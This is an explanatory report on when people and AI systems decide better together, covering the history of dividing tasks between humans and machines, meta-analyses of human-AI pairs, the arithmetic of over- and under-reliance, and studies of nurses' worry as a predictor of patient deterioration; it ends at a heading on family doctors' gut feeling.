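# Human judgement and machine perception: when people and AI work better together, and when people rely on AI too much

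## The proposed division of labour and the terms it needs

Hospitals, sports leagues and car makers increasingly pair a person with an AI system and leave the decision, or the final say, to the person. The usual argument for this arrangement is that it divides the labour. The machine takes in more signals than a person could, in finer detail and for longer without a break. The person is present, works out what the signals mean in the particular case, and is responsible for what happens next.

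The proposal is to combine people and machines so that each supplies what the other lacks. On a hospital ward, for example, a bedside monitor records a patient's heart rhythm, breathing and blood oxygen all night and sounds an alarm when a value leaves its set range. A nurse with several other patients sees this one for only a few minutes at a time, but can notice things the monitor can't: that the patient's skin is clammy, that the patient answers more slowly than at supper, or that the oxygen reading fell only because the sensor slipped off a finger.

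The proposal is partly right, since nurses' unease about a patient helps somewhat to predict who will come to harm. But across published experiments, people and AI working together have on average done worse than the better of the two working alone. So the proposal is missing something, which its history helps to identify.

### From Fitts's list to prediction and judgement

The best-known early version is a list by ten psychologists advising on American air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) lists what people did better than the machines of the day and what the machines did better.

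| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
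| Inductive reasoning | Doing many complex things at once |
| Judgement | |

In 1951, Fitts and colleagues put both judgement and perception in the human column. Today's proposal leaves judgement there but gives perception to the machine. Assigning perception to humans was reasonable in 1951, because the eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, and no instrument then could recognise a familiar car from any angle and under any amount of dust. Fitts and colleagues did note that machines could respond to energy outside the range of human eyes and ears, and they warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do.

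By "judgement" they meant an experienced controller's ability to meet a new kind of emergency by recalling similar cases and acting on the resemblance. Their rule was that decisions should be made close to the source of the information. Pilots know about ice on the wings and the fuel remaining, so they should make the flying decisions, while ground controllers know the traffic over a wide area, so they should plan its flow. This is an early form of the argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot, and it rests entirely on who has which information.

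The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider extended the idea from control rooms to thinking in general. In the 1950s he logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparation such as finding data, converting units and plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he therefore proposed that computers do this routine work while people set the goals, choose the criteria, evaluate the results and deal with the rare situations that no program covers. He thought that machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually, and that the partnership would last until then, which might be 10 years or 500.

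Economists later made the split exact. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the standard account of a choice under uncertainty. Someone picks an action *x*. The payoff, *u(x, θ)*, depends on the action and on a state of the world, *θ*, that the person cannot see. Given some evidence *s*, the best action is the one that maximises the expected payoff:

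max over *x* of ∫ *u(x, θ)* d*F(θ | s)*

Here *F(θ | s)* is the probability of each state given the evidence. Supplying that probability is prediction, which Agrawal and colleagues define as using known information to generate new information. They reserve the word judgement for the slow, laborious work of finding out the payoffs *u*, which textbooks usually take as given.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose (the figures are invented) that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $200 and refusing an honest customer costs $50 in lost goodwill. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the bank should refuse when 200*p* is greater than 50(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 0.2. If refusing an honest customer costs $200 instead, the threshold rises to 0.5. A model can estimate *p*, but somebody still has to decide whether the lost goodwill is worth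 $50 or $200.

Agrawal and colleagues state explicitly that their model assumes this somebody must be human. Their earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), describes how this assumption could fail. Every time a person overrides the machine because of some hidden cost, the override becomes data. With enough overrides, the machine can predict when the cost will arise, and prediction replaces judgement. Rare events, privacy rules and workers who don't want to train their replacements slow this down.

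The 2018 model also implies that better prediction raises the value of only some kinds of judgement. Without a good prediction, a cautious person takes the safe option, and only discovering a hidden opportunity would change that choice. With a good prediction, the person takes the risky option more often, so their judgement is useful mainly for spotting hidden drawbacks that would be reasons not to go ahead.

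### Bainbridge's objection

All of these schemes assign tasks as if the person would stay the same afterwards. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge thought this was the mistake. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody had worked out how to automate. The operator's job was mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

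Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can change the state of a plant with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, a loss of unaided ability usually called deskilling, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may have become a novice again. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

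Operators also lose their knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in by an alarm does not have that time. Constant monitoring does not solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if the designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging when it has made a bad one.

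Fitts and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their skill in manual control, and they judged people to be such poor monitors that machines should monitor people instead. The ward follows that advice, since the monitor tracks the patient and the nurse acts, but the rest of the objection still applies. A nurse who looks in less often because the monitor is running gets less practice at reading patients and, when called to a bed, doesn't know how that patient seemed an hour earlier.

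Bainbridge, like other writers of the time, concluded that it was no longer enough to give the person and the machine the tasks each does best. A designer also has to ask how the two will work together and how the person will stay good at the job.

### Embodied judgement

Judgement in the economists' sense does not require a body, since someone at a desk can decide what a lost customer costs. The claim made for the nurse is stronger. It concerns what this report calls embodied judgement, which draws on physical presence, trained senses and hands, and a stake in the outcome. Most of the argument for it comes from three thinkers.

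Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. People can pick a familiar face out of a crowd, for example, usually without being able to say how. Skilled work relies heavily on such tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and example because nobody can write it all down. Tacit knowledge is hard to program, but a machine may still learn it if there are enough recorded examples. Agrawal and colleagues observe in their 2019 chapter that machine learning recognises faces, Polanyi's own example, by matching names to image data, without anyone having to spell out the rule.

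The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how a learner moves from following rules to seeing directly what a situation calls for. On their account, this change depends on involvement, because at some point rules no longer determine what matters, and the learner has to choose and then feels responsible for the result. Having a stake in the outcome is therefore useful in practice, since caring about mistakes is part of how people become experts. Hubert Dreyfus's best-known criticism of AI was about programs built from explicit rules, so it applies less to systems that learn from examples.

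The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made having a stake central to judgement. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he separates judgement from reckoning, the calculation at which AI excels. The essay *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes his definition of judgement as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and fitted to the situation. Smith advised using AI for reckoning while people strengthen their commitment to judgement. His distinction concerns how a thinker relates to the world, so a high test score does not refute it. For the same reason, it cannot be used to predict whether the nurse or the software will be right more often.

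Taken together, these arguments run together three different advantages that a person on the spot may have.

One is contextual information, which is what the person knows about the case that the AI was not given. The nurse may have heard from the patient's daughter about a drug missing from the record. That is valuable, but the nurse can type it in in ten seconds, and then the advantage is gone. The pilot's knowledge of the fuel gauge was an advantage of this kind only until aircraft could send the reading to the ground.

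Perception and skill that need a body are harder to hand over to AI. Someone has to be in the room to feel that a patient's hand is cold, or to turn the patient and look at their back, and turning the patient changes what there is to see. A new sensor might capture some of this, but how much depends on the task.

The nurse is responsible for the outcome and answers to the patient, the employer and the law. Giving the monitor more data or sensors does not transfer that responsibility to it, though being responsible does not by itself make anyone more accurate.

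Confusing these can lead us to misread evidence. If doctors beat an AI because they had the patient's notes and it did not, the result shows that the notes were useful, but it isn't evidence for embodied judgement.

### Perceptual range

The machine contributes perceptual range, meaning how much it can sense. It may detect more signals or finer detail than a person can, examine more images, or watch for longer. The advantage is clear in narrow tasks. For example, the clip on a patient's finger estimates blood oxygen from how the tissue absorbs red and infrared light, and people can't see infrared. Endurance may be the most dependable advantage, because human attention to a display where little happens lasts only about half an hour.

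This does not extend to AI in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Of all the models' wrong answers, 73 per cent were failures of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to prevent these failures. Turning down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reduced the share of question groups it answered with complete consistency by 42 percentage points in mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 in vision.

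The 73 per cent figure calls for caution because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, more than half included an image, and an AI judge sorted the errors by cause (a second AI judge agreed on 84 per cent of them). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has also closed much of the gap, with full consistency on 90 per cent of the vision groups and 98 per cent of the mathematical ones. Still, *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

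On the candidate questions, human volunteers did best at vision and worst at mathematics and reasoning, while the models were strongest at mathematics and weakest at vision. The two groups did not answer the same set of questions, so only their rankings of the subjects can be compared, not their scores. The pattern roughly matches the 1951 list, which put people ahead at seeing and machines ahead at computing. Anyone claiming that "the AI sees more" should therefore specify which system and which task they mean.

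### Terms for judging the pair

Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. For example, a radiologist might find 80 of 100 tumours alone, the software 90, and the two together 93. Augmentation requires only that the person do better with the AI than without it. If the same radiologist found 86 tumours with the software's help, that would count as augmentation, even though the software alone would have found 90. Economists use "augmentation" in another sense. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, describes AI as augmenting workers when it makes them more productive without taking over their tasks.

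Which of these a pair achieves depends on two kinds of error. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right, as when a doctor sees a fracture, reads "no fracture" on the screen and sends the patient home. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong, as when a nurse silences a correct alarm because the patient looks well.

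Some invented numbers show how the errors add up. Out of 100 scans, a doctor and an AI are both right on 75 and both wrong on 5. Only the doctor is right on another 5, and only the AI on the other 15, so the doctor alone scores 80 and the AI alone scores 90. Suppose the doctor now sees the AI's answers before deciding, gives up 2 of the 5 answers that only the doctor had right (over-reliance), and rejects 5 of the 15 that only the AI had right (under-reliance). The pair scores 75 + 3 + 10 = 88, which beats the doctor but not the AI (augmentation without complementarity). If the doctor had rejected only 2 of the 15, the pair would have scored 91 and beaten both.

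In general, the pair beats the AI alone only if the person corrects more of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. When the AI is very accurate, the person has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. Greater accuracy may also add nothing if the AI improves only on scans that the doctor already reads correctly. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) formally reaches the related conclusion that training an AI for accuracy alone is generally not the best policy, because its value depends on the human decisions around it.

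Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a pharmacist doesn't check a dose because the screen shows no warning. Automation bias is a habit, while over-reliance is a particular case in which that habit leads someone to accept a wrong answer. When the software is right, the pharmacist's habit does no harm and nobody notices it.

Some of the habit may be sensible. In the 2018 model of Agrawal and colleagues, a person who oversees many kinds of decision does best to leave some of them to the machine, including some that their own input would have improved, because spreading their attention over all of them makes their judgement worse on each. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), by the same economists, models a physician who puts less effort into a diagnosis once an AI aid is available, and the diagnosis still becomes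 more accurate. That result depends on the assumption that the aid simply adds to the physician's own accuracy, which leaves out advice that moves a physician from a right answer to a wrong one.

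## When a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

The broadest evidence on human-AI pairs comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well the AI did it alone, and how well the two did it together.

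The experiments scored performance in different units, such as accuracy, error or quality. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted 370 results into an effect size called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and *J* is a correction factor just below 1 that matters only for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the pair scores about 2.3 points below its comparison.

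Vaccaro and colleagues got the average of −0.23 by comparing pairs with the better of the two parties working alone. Compared with people alone, the pairs did better, with a *g* of 0.64 (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.74). On average, then, the pairs showed augmentation without complementarity, and letting the stronger party work alone would have produced better scores. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because smaller studies reported larger gains over people alone, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

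The results varied widely around these averages, and some pairs did beat both parties. Two features of the experiments help to explain which.

| Pairs compared with the better party alone | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
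| Person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The estimated gain for creating content comes from only 34 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Combining people and AI fairly clearly worked better for creating content than for making decisions, but whether it beat the better of the two at creating is less certain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing or drawing needs both an idea, which a person may supply, and a lot of routine filling in, which the AI can do. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments gave each party its own part of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

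It matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. One research team ran two tasks with the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate in both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. When classifying photographs of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which is better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it.

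Part of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that the AI was better than people at judging the reviews but worse at judging the birds. The AI helped people more with the reviews, where they gained 14 points, than with the birds, where they gained 9. But the pairs judging reviews had to beat the AI's score of 73, while those judging birds only had to improve on people's own score of 81. When the person is better than the AI, any pair that beats the person alone (augmentation) also beats the better of the two (complementarity), and augmentation is common.

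These experiments ended in mid-2023, when few studies had tested people working with generative AI. An update by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure uses only 171 effect sizes, because most researchers had not tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The update suggests that the loss has persisted, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest that the loss was already fading.

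AI agents did nearly all the work for this update, from finding papers to extracting numbers. An auditing agent built on another company's model found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers, but both this audit and the human checks were small.

The update also changes the earlier findings in two ways. When the person was stronger alone, pairs no longer beat people by a wide margin, so the bird result may be a poor guide to generative AI. Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the second result as something to investigate further, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with divided labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

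### How a pair can lose to the AI

The earlier example of 100 scans showed how a person's wrong choices can make a pair less accurate than the AI alone. A larger example shows how well the person has to choose to prevent that. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a person is right in 800. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is just as likely to be wrong on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others.

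| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 720 + 180 + 80 = 980. But a real person who disagrees with the AI doesn't know which of them is right. Suppose the person follows the AI in 70 per cent of the 180 cases where only the AI is right, and holds firm in 50 per cent of the 80 cases where only the person is right. The pair then scores

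720 + (0.7 × 180) + (0.5 × 80) = 720 + 126 + 40 = 886

This is better than the person alone but 14 correct answers short of the AI alone. The person corrected 40 of the AI's errors but replaced 54 of its right answers with wrong ones. To match the AI, the person would have to correct 54 errors, by keeping their own answer in 54 of the 80 cases (67.5 per cent) where only they are right.

More generally, let *h* be the share of the 80 cases in which the person rightly holds firm, and *r* the share of the 180 in which they wrongly do so. The pair beats the AI when 80*h* is greater than 180*r*, or

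*h* ÷ *r* > 180 ÷ 80 = 2.25

The person must be more than 2.25 times as likely to override the AI when right as when wrong. In the example, the ratio is only 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7. Someone who overrides the AI equally often whether right or wrong has a ratio of 1 and will do worse than the AI, however rarely they do so.

The required ratio rises steeply as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 990 cases instead of 900, and errors are still independent, only the AI is right in 198 cases and only the person in 8. The person must then be about 25 times as likely to keep their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong.

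Overlapping errors also raise the required ratio. In the earlier example, where the AI is right in 900 cases, the person might be right in only 20 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, instead of 80. The AI alone is then right in 120 cases, so the ratio has to exceed 6. If the person shares all 100 of the AI's errors, both are right in 800 cases, the AI alone is right in 100, and the person alone is never right. Even always choosing the better answer would then score 900, the same as the AI alone, and every override would do harm.

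### Measuring when people give way

The 70 and 50 per cent in the example correspond to two kinds of reliance. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) call it AI reliance when the final answer is the AI's and self-reliance when it is the person's own. They follow Schemmer and colleagues in calling reliance appropriate when someone who starts out wrong follows correct advice, or someone who starts out right ignores wrong advice.

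To measure this, researchers ask people for an answer, show them the AI's, and then ask for a final answer. The person in the example relied on the AI in 70 per cent of the cases that called for it (appropriate AI reliance) and under-relied on it in the other 30 per cent. They relied on their own judgement in 50 per cent of the cases that called for that (appropriate self-reliance) and over-relied on the AI in the other 50 per cent.

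In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) formalised the break-even point as a theorem. If the pair always keeps an answer the person and the AI agree on, it beats both of them exactly when two conditions hold: the AI errors the person corrects outnumber the right AI answers the person rejects, and the AI's advice corrects more of the person's errors than it causes. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough because it implies the second.

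They also counted how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred in seven clinical studies. The last two columns below, calculated from those counts, show the share of cases in which clinicians took correct advice after starting out wrong, and the share in which they kept a correct answer against wrong advice. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Took right advice | Kept right answer |
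|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 91 |
| Heart tracings | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 86 |
| Bleeding in bowel videos | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 85 |
| Inflammation in capsule videos | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 85 |
| Ulcerative colitis videos | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 78 |
| Colorectal lesion videos | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 64 |
| Spine X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 90 |

The pairs beat both the clinicians and the AI only in the last three studies, the only ones where the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the main problem was under-reliance. Clinicians stuck to a wrong answer against right advice 1,339 times, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 169 times. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, instead attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

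That may partly reflect the method. Clinicians in all seven studies committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it, and five of the studies used a simulated AI. The colitis study also shows that a pair can succeed even when the clinician relies on the AI poorly. Clinicians there took right advice only a third of the time, but that was enough because they only had to beat their own score.

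Ferrario and colleagues warn against treating complementarity as the only goal. It is a relative standard, so an unskilled person and a bad AI can meet it by being less bad together than either is alone. People can check it only once they know the right answers, so it doesn't help them while they are deciding. It also doesn't account for the time and effort behind the gain. An extra percentage point of accuracy may not be worth having if every case takes twice as long.

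### Why no simple rule is safe

If people are poor at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, a fixed rule might do it for them, such as averaging the two or going with whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe in general.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a probability, and a rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. Both parties are calibrated, meaning that of the patients to whom one of them gives a 70 per cent chance of disease, 70 per cent have it. The theorem states that unless a rule in effect always follows the same party, it will do worse than both parties in some possible situations.

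Calibration describes a party's record over all its cases, but the pair needs to know that party's record on the cases where the other disagrees. Suppose an AI is 95 per cent sure of disease in each of 100 scans and is right about 95 of them, and a doctor disagrees with it about five. The pair should follow the doctor on all five if those are the scans the AI got wrong, and the AI on all five if it got them right. The AI is 95 per cent sure either way, so the pair can't tell from its confidence alone whom to follow.

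The theorem leaves one exception. When a calibrated party is completely certain, it is always right, so following it is safe. One party can therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. Selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases it is sure of and people decide the rest, relies on similar reasoning. Strictly, though, the guarantee requires total certainty, so it does not cover cases where the AI is 99 per cent sure.

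This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that most combinations fail. Peng and colleagues point to two conditions under which combining opinions does work. One is that the opinions are independent, which is why a majority of jurors can be more accurate than any single juror. But nobody can guarantee independence when a doctor and an AI look at the same scan. The other is a record of how both did on past cases. A hospital that logged the doctor's opinion, the AI's opinion and the eventual diagnosis might learn, for example, that the doctor is usually right when the two disagree about a child's diagnosis.

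*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions about how confidence relates to accuracy, once the person's and the AI's errors overlap beyond some threshold, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. With that much overlap, they disagree mostly on cases where neither has much information, so their confidence does little to indicate who is right. The threshold depends on how accurate each is and how well each can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

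People can make the problem worse by taking the AI's agreement as independent confirmation even though both opinions rest on the same data, an error called correlation neglect. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the analysis to teams of several people and AIs, where the result also depends on who takes part and in what order they consult one another.

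### When the two can talk

These limits apply to choosing between two finished answers or combining them. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude conversation, in which a person and an AI may reach an answer that neither had at the start.

Some evidence suggests that conversation helps. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two older language models. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o alone got 71 and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People working with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o alone.

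People improved even on questions that the model could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. The researchers attribute this to people getting useful material from the model, checking it for errors and judging when to rely on it. Skill at working with the model was partly separate from skill at solving the problems alone. People who were better at inferring the AI's knowledge gained more from using it, although they did no better without it.

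Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to 1,621 people who had received one-way advice from an AI, with explanations but no chance to reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Dialogue may not fully explain the difference, since the one-way data came from other tasks: judging the sentiment of texts and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. Still, the difference suggests that the discouraging average for decision tasks may mainly reflect one way of using AI, in which the person reads a verdict and then accepts or rejects it.

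### When better AI makes people try less

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the person's accuracy stays fixed as the AI improves. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, an employer wants to find a good project. The AI finds one with probability *E*, and a worker finds one with probability *e*, which depends on how much effort the worker makes. The worker dislikes making an effort.

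Suppose the AI's choice stands whenever it finds a project. The worker's effort then matters only in the remaining 1 − *E* of cases, so the worker has less reason to make any. The worker keeps trying harder until the cost of a little more effort equals its expected benefit:

*c*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*

Here *b* is what the worker gains from a successful project of their own choosing, and *c*′(*e*) is the cost of slightly more effort. In the simplest version, where *b* is 1 and the cost of effort is *e*²/2, this gives *e* = 1 − *E*. If the worker and the employer also want the same projects, the chance that one party or the other finds a good one is

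*E* + (1 − *E*)²

Without an AI (*E* = 0), the worker makes full effort and always succeeds. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the worker makes half the effort and the chance of success falls to 50 + 25 = 75 per cent. The chance rises to 84 per cent with an AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and returns to 100 per cent only with a perfect AI.

These numbers depend on two strong assumptions: that a worker making full effort never fails, and that effort falls one for one as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues show that if effort responds weakly enough, a better AI is always worth having. This fits the model by Agrawal and colleagues in which a physician with an AI aid tries less but still diagnoses more accurately. If effort responds strongly, an employer may do better with an AI that is less reliable than the best available. The employer may also do better to leave the final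 decision to the worker, who then tries harder because the AI's suggestion matters only when the worker has found nothing. An employer might prefer an AI whose suggestions the worker dislikes, since the worker will try harder to avoid them.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested each person's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or essentially always. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. The main analysis leaves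 out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI given to the recruiter | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiter | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | about 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI did slightly better than those with the stronger one, but the gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point score that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, but it was still only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to think for themselves, got most of the benefit of the weaker AI. The same habit hurt their results when the AI was perfect, because they overrode it more.

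People often retell the study as a warning that good AI makes its users careless. Mollick, a business professor, writes in the book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the stronger AI scored about two points higher than those with none, although that difference could also be due to chance.

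Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises a more basic objection. The stronger AI would have scored 85 per cent by itself, more than any group of recruiters working with an imperfect AI. Recruiters who used the stronger AI followed it only about three-quarters of the time, and would have been more than ten points more accurate if they had always followed it.

Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy explains the difference between the groups. The instructions described the stronger AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the wording may have mattered more than the percentages. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a repeat of the experiment, but is more hopeful that the difference in effort would remain.

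Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger AI, which is a large difference. The weaker AI made them look harder. Recruiters with the stronger AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the difference does not show that good AI made anyone try less.

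## Nurses and family doctors who sense that a patient is in danger

Dell'Acqua's recruiters never met the applicants they judged, but nurses and family doctors see their patients in person. Their work is therefore a good place to look for any information that a person gets from being present and a machine lacks. Many hospitals already act as if such information exists. They let nurses call a rapid-response team, which helps ward patients who suddenly get worse, simply because they are worried about a patient. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues note in *The fifth vital sign?* (2019) that worry is the most common reason for these calls.

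### Nurses' worry

The early evidence for this practice relied on hindsight. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review, found that nurses often described worrying before a patient's vital signs changed, but warned that this retrospective evidence might be biased. A nurse may well remember feeling uneasy about a patient who later collapsed but forget feeling just as uneasy about several who recovered. Studies can avoid this bias by recording nurses' worry before anyone knows the outcome.

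Researchers at a 500-bed teaching hospital used the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS), which has nine indicators: breathing, circulation, temperature, mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of recovery, the patient's own report of feeling unwell, and anything else the nurse notices. Nurses on three surgical wards filled it in once a shift and whenever they felt worried. Of 3,522 patients, 102 died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care.

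The table gives each predictor's area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came to harm had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Nurse's worry alone | 0.81 |
| The nine indicators | 0.85 |
| Early warning score based on vital signs | 0.86 |
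| Indicators and early warning score together | 0.91 |

The nurses' impressions predicted harm slightly less well than the vital signs did, but the two together predicted it better than either alone. This suggests that the nurses noticed something that the vital signs didn't reflect. The gain still needs checking in other hospitals, because a model with more inputs usually fits the data it was built on better.

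Nurses' worry also led to few unnecessary calls. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) looked at a year of DENWIS data and found 18,727 occasions when a patient's vital signs were normal. Nurses were worried on 605 of them but called a doctor on only 62, and more than half of those calls led to a necessary intervention. The nurses were evidently choosing which worries to act on, so a system that alerted a doctor to every worry might not do as well.

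Romero-Brufau and colleagues asked nurses on four units at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. The nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers examined each case without knowing the nurse's rating, and in 380 cases (77 per cent) a majority agreed that the patient was getting worse.

Few of the high ratings were followed by a transfer to intensive care within a day. The risk of a transfer was normally 0.15 per cent a day. It rose to 2.6 per cent after a rating of 3 or 4, and to 5.8 per cent after a 4, which is 38 times the normal risk. Even after a 4, about 94 per cent of patients were not transferred within a day.

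Transfers are a poor test of whether the nurse was right, however, because the nurse's worry affects them. After a rating of 4, nurses called a doctor or other senior clinician 98 per cent of the time. A correct alarm looks false if the call led to treatment that kept the patient on the ward, while any alarm that led to a cautious transfer looks correct, whether or not the patient needed to move. The 77 per cent figure does not show how many deteriorations the nurses missed, because reviewers saw only the cases nurses had flagged.

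The Mayo study also doesn't show that worry adds anything to the vital signs, since the nurses could see those too. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that it must, because the nurses' ratings predicted transfers better than most published warning scores, but those scores were tested on other patients in other hospitals. The DENWIS study is better evidence because it compared worry and vital signs on the same patients.

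### Family doctors' gut feeling about cancer

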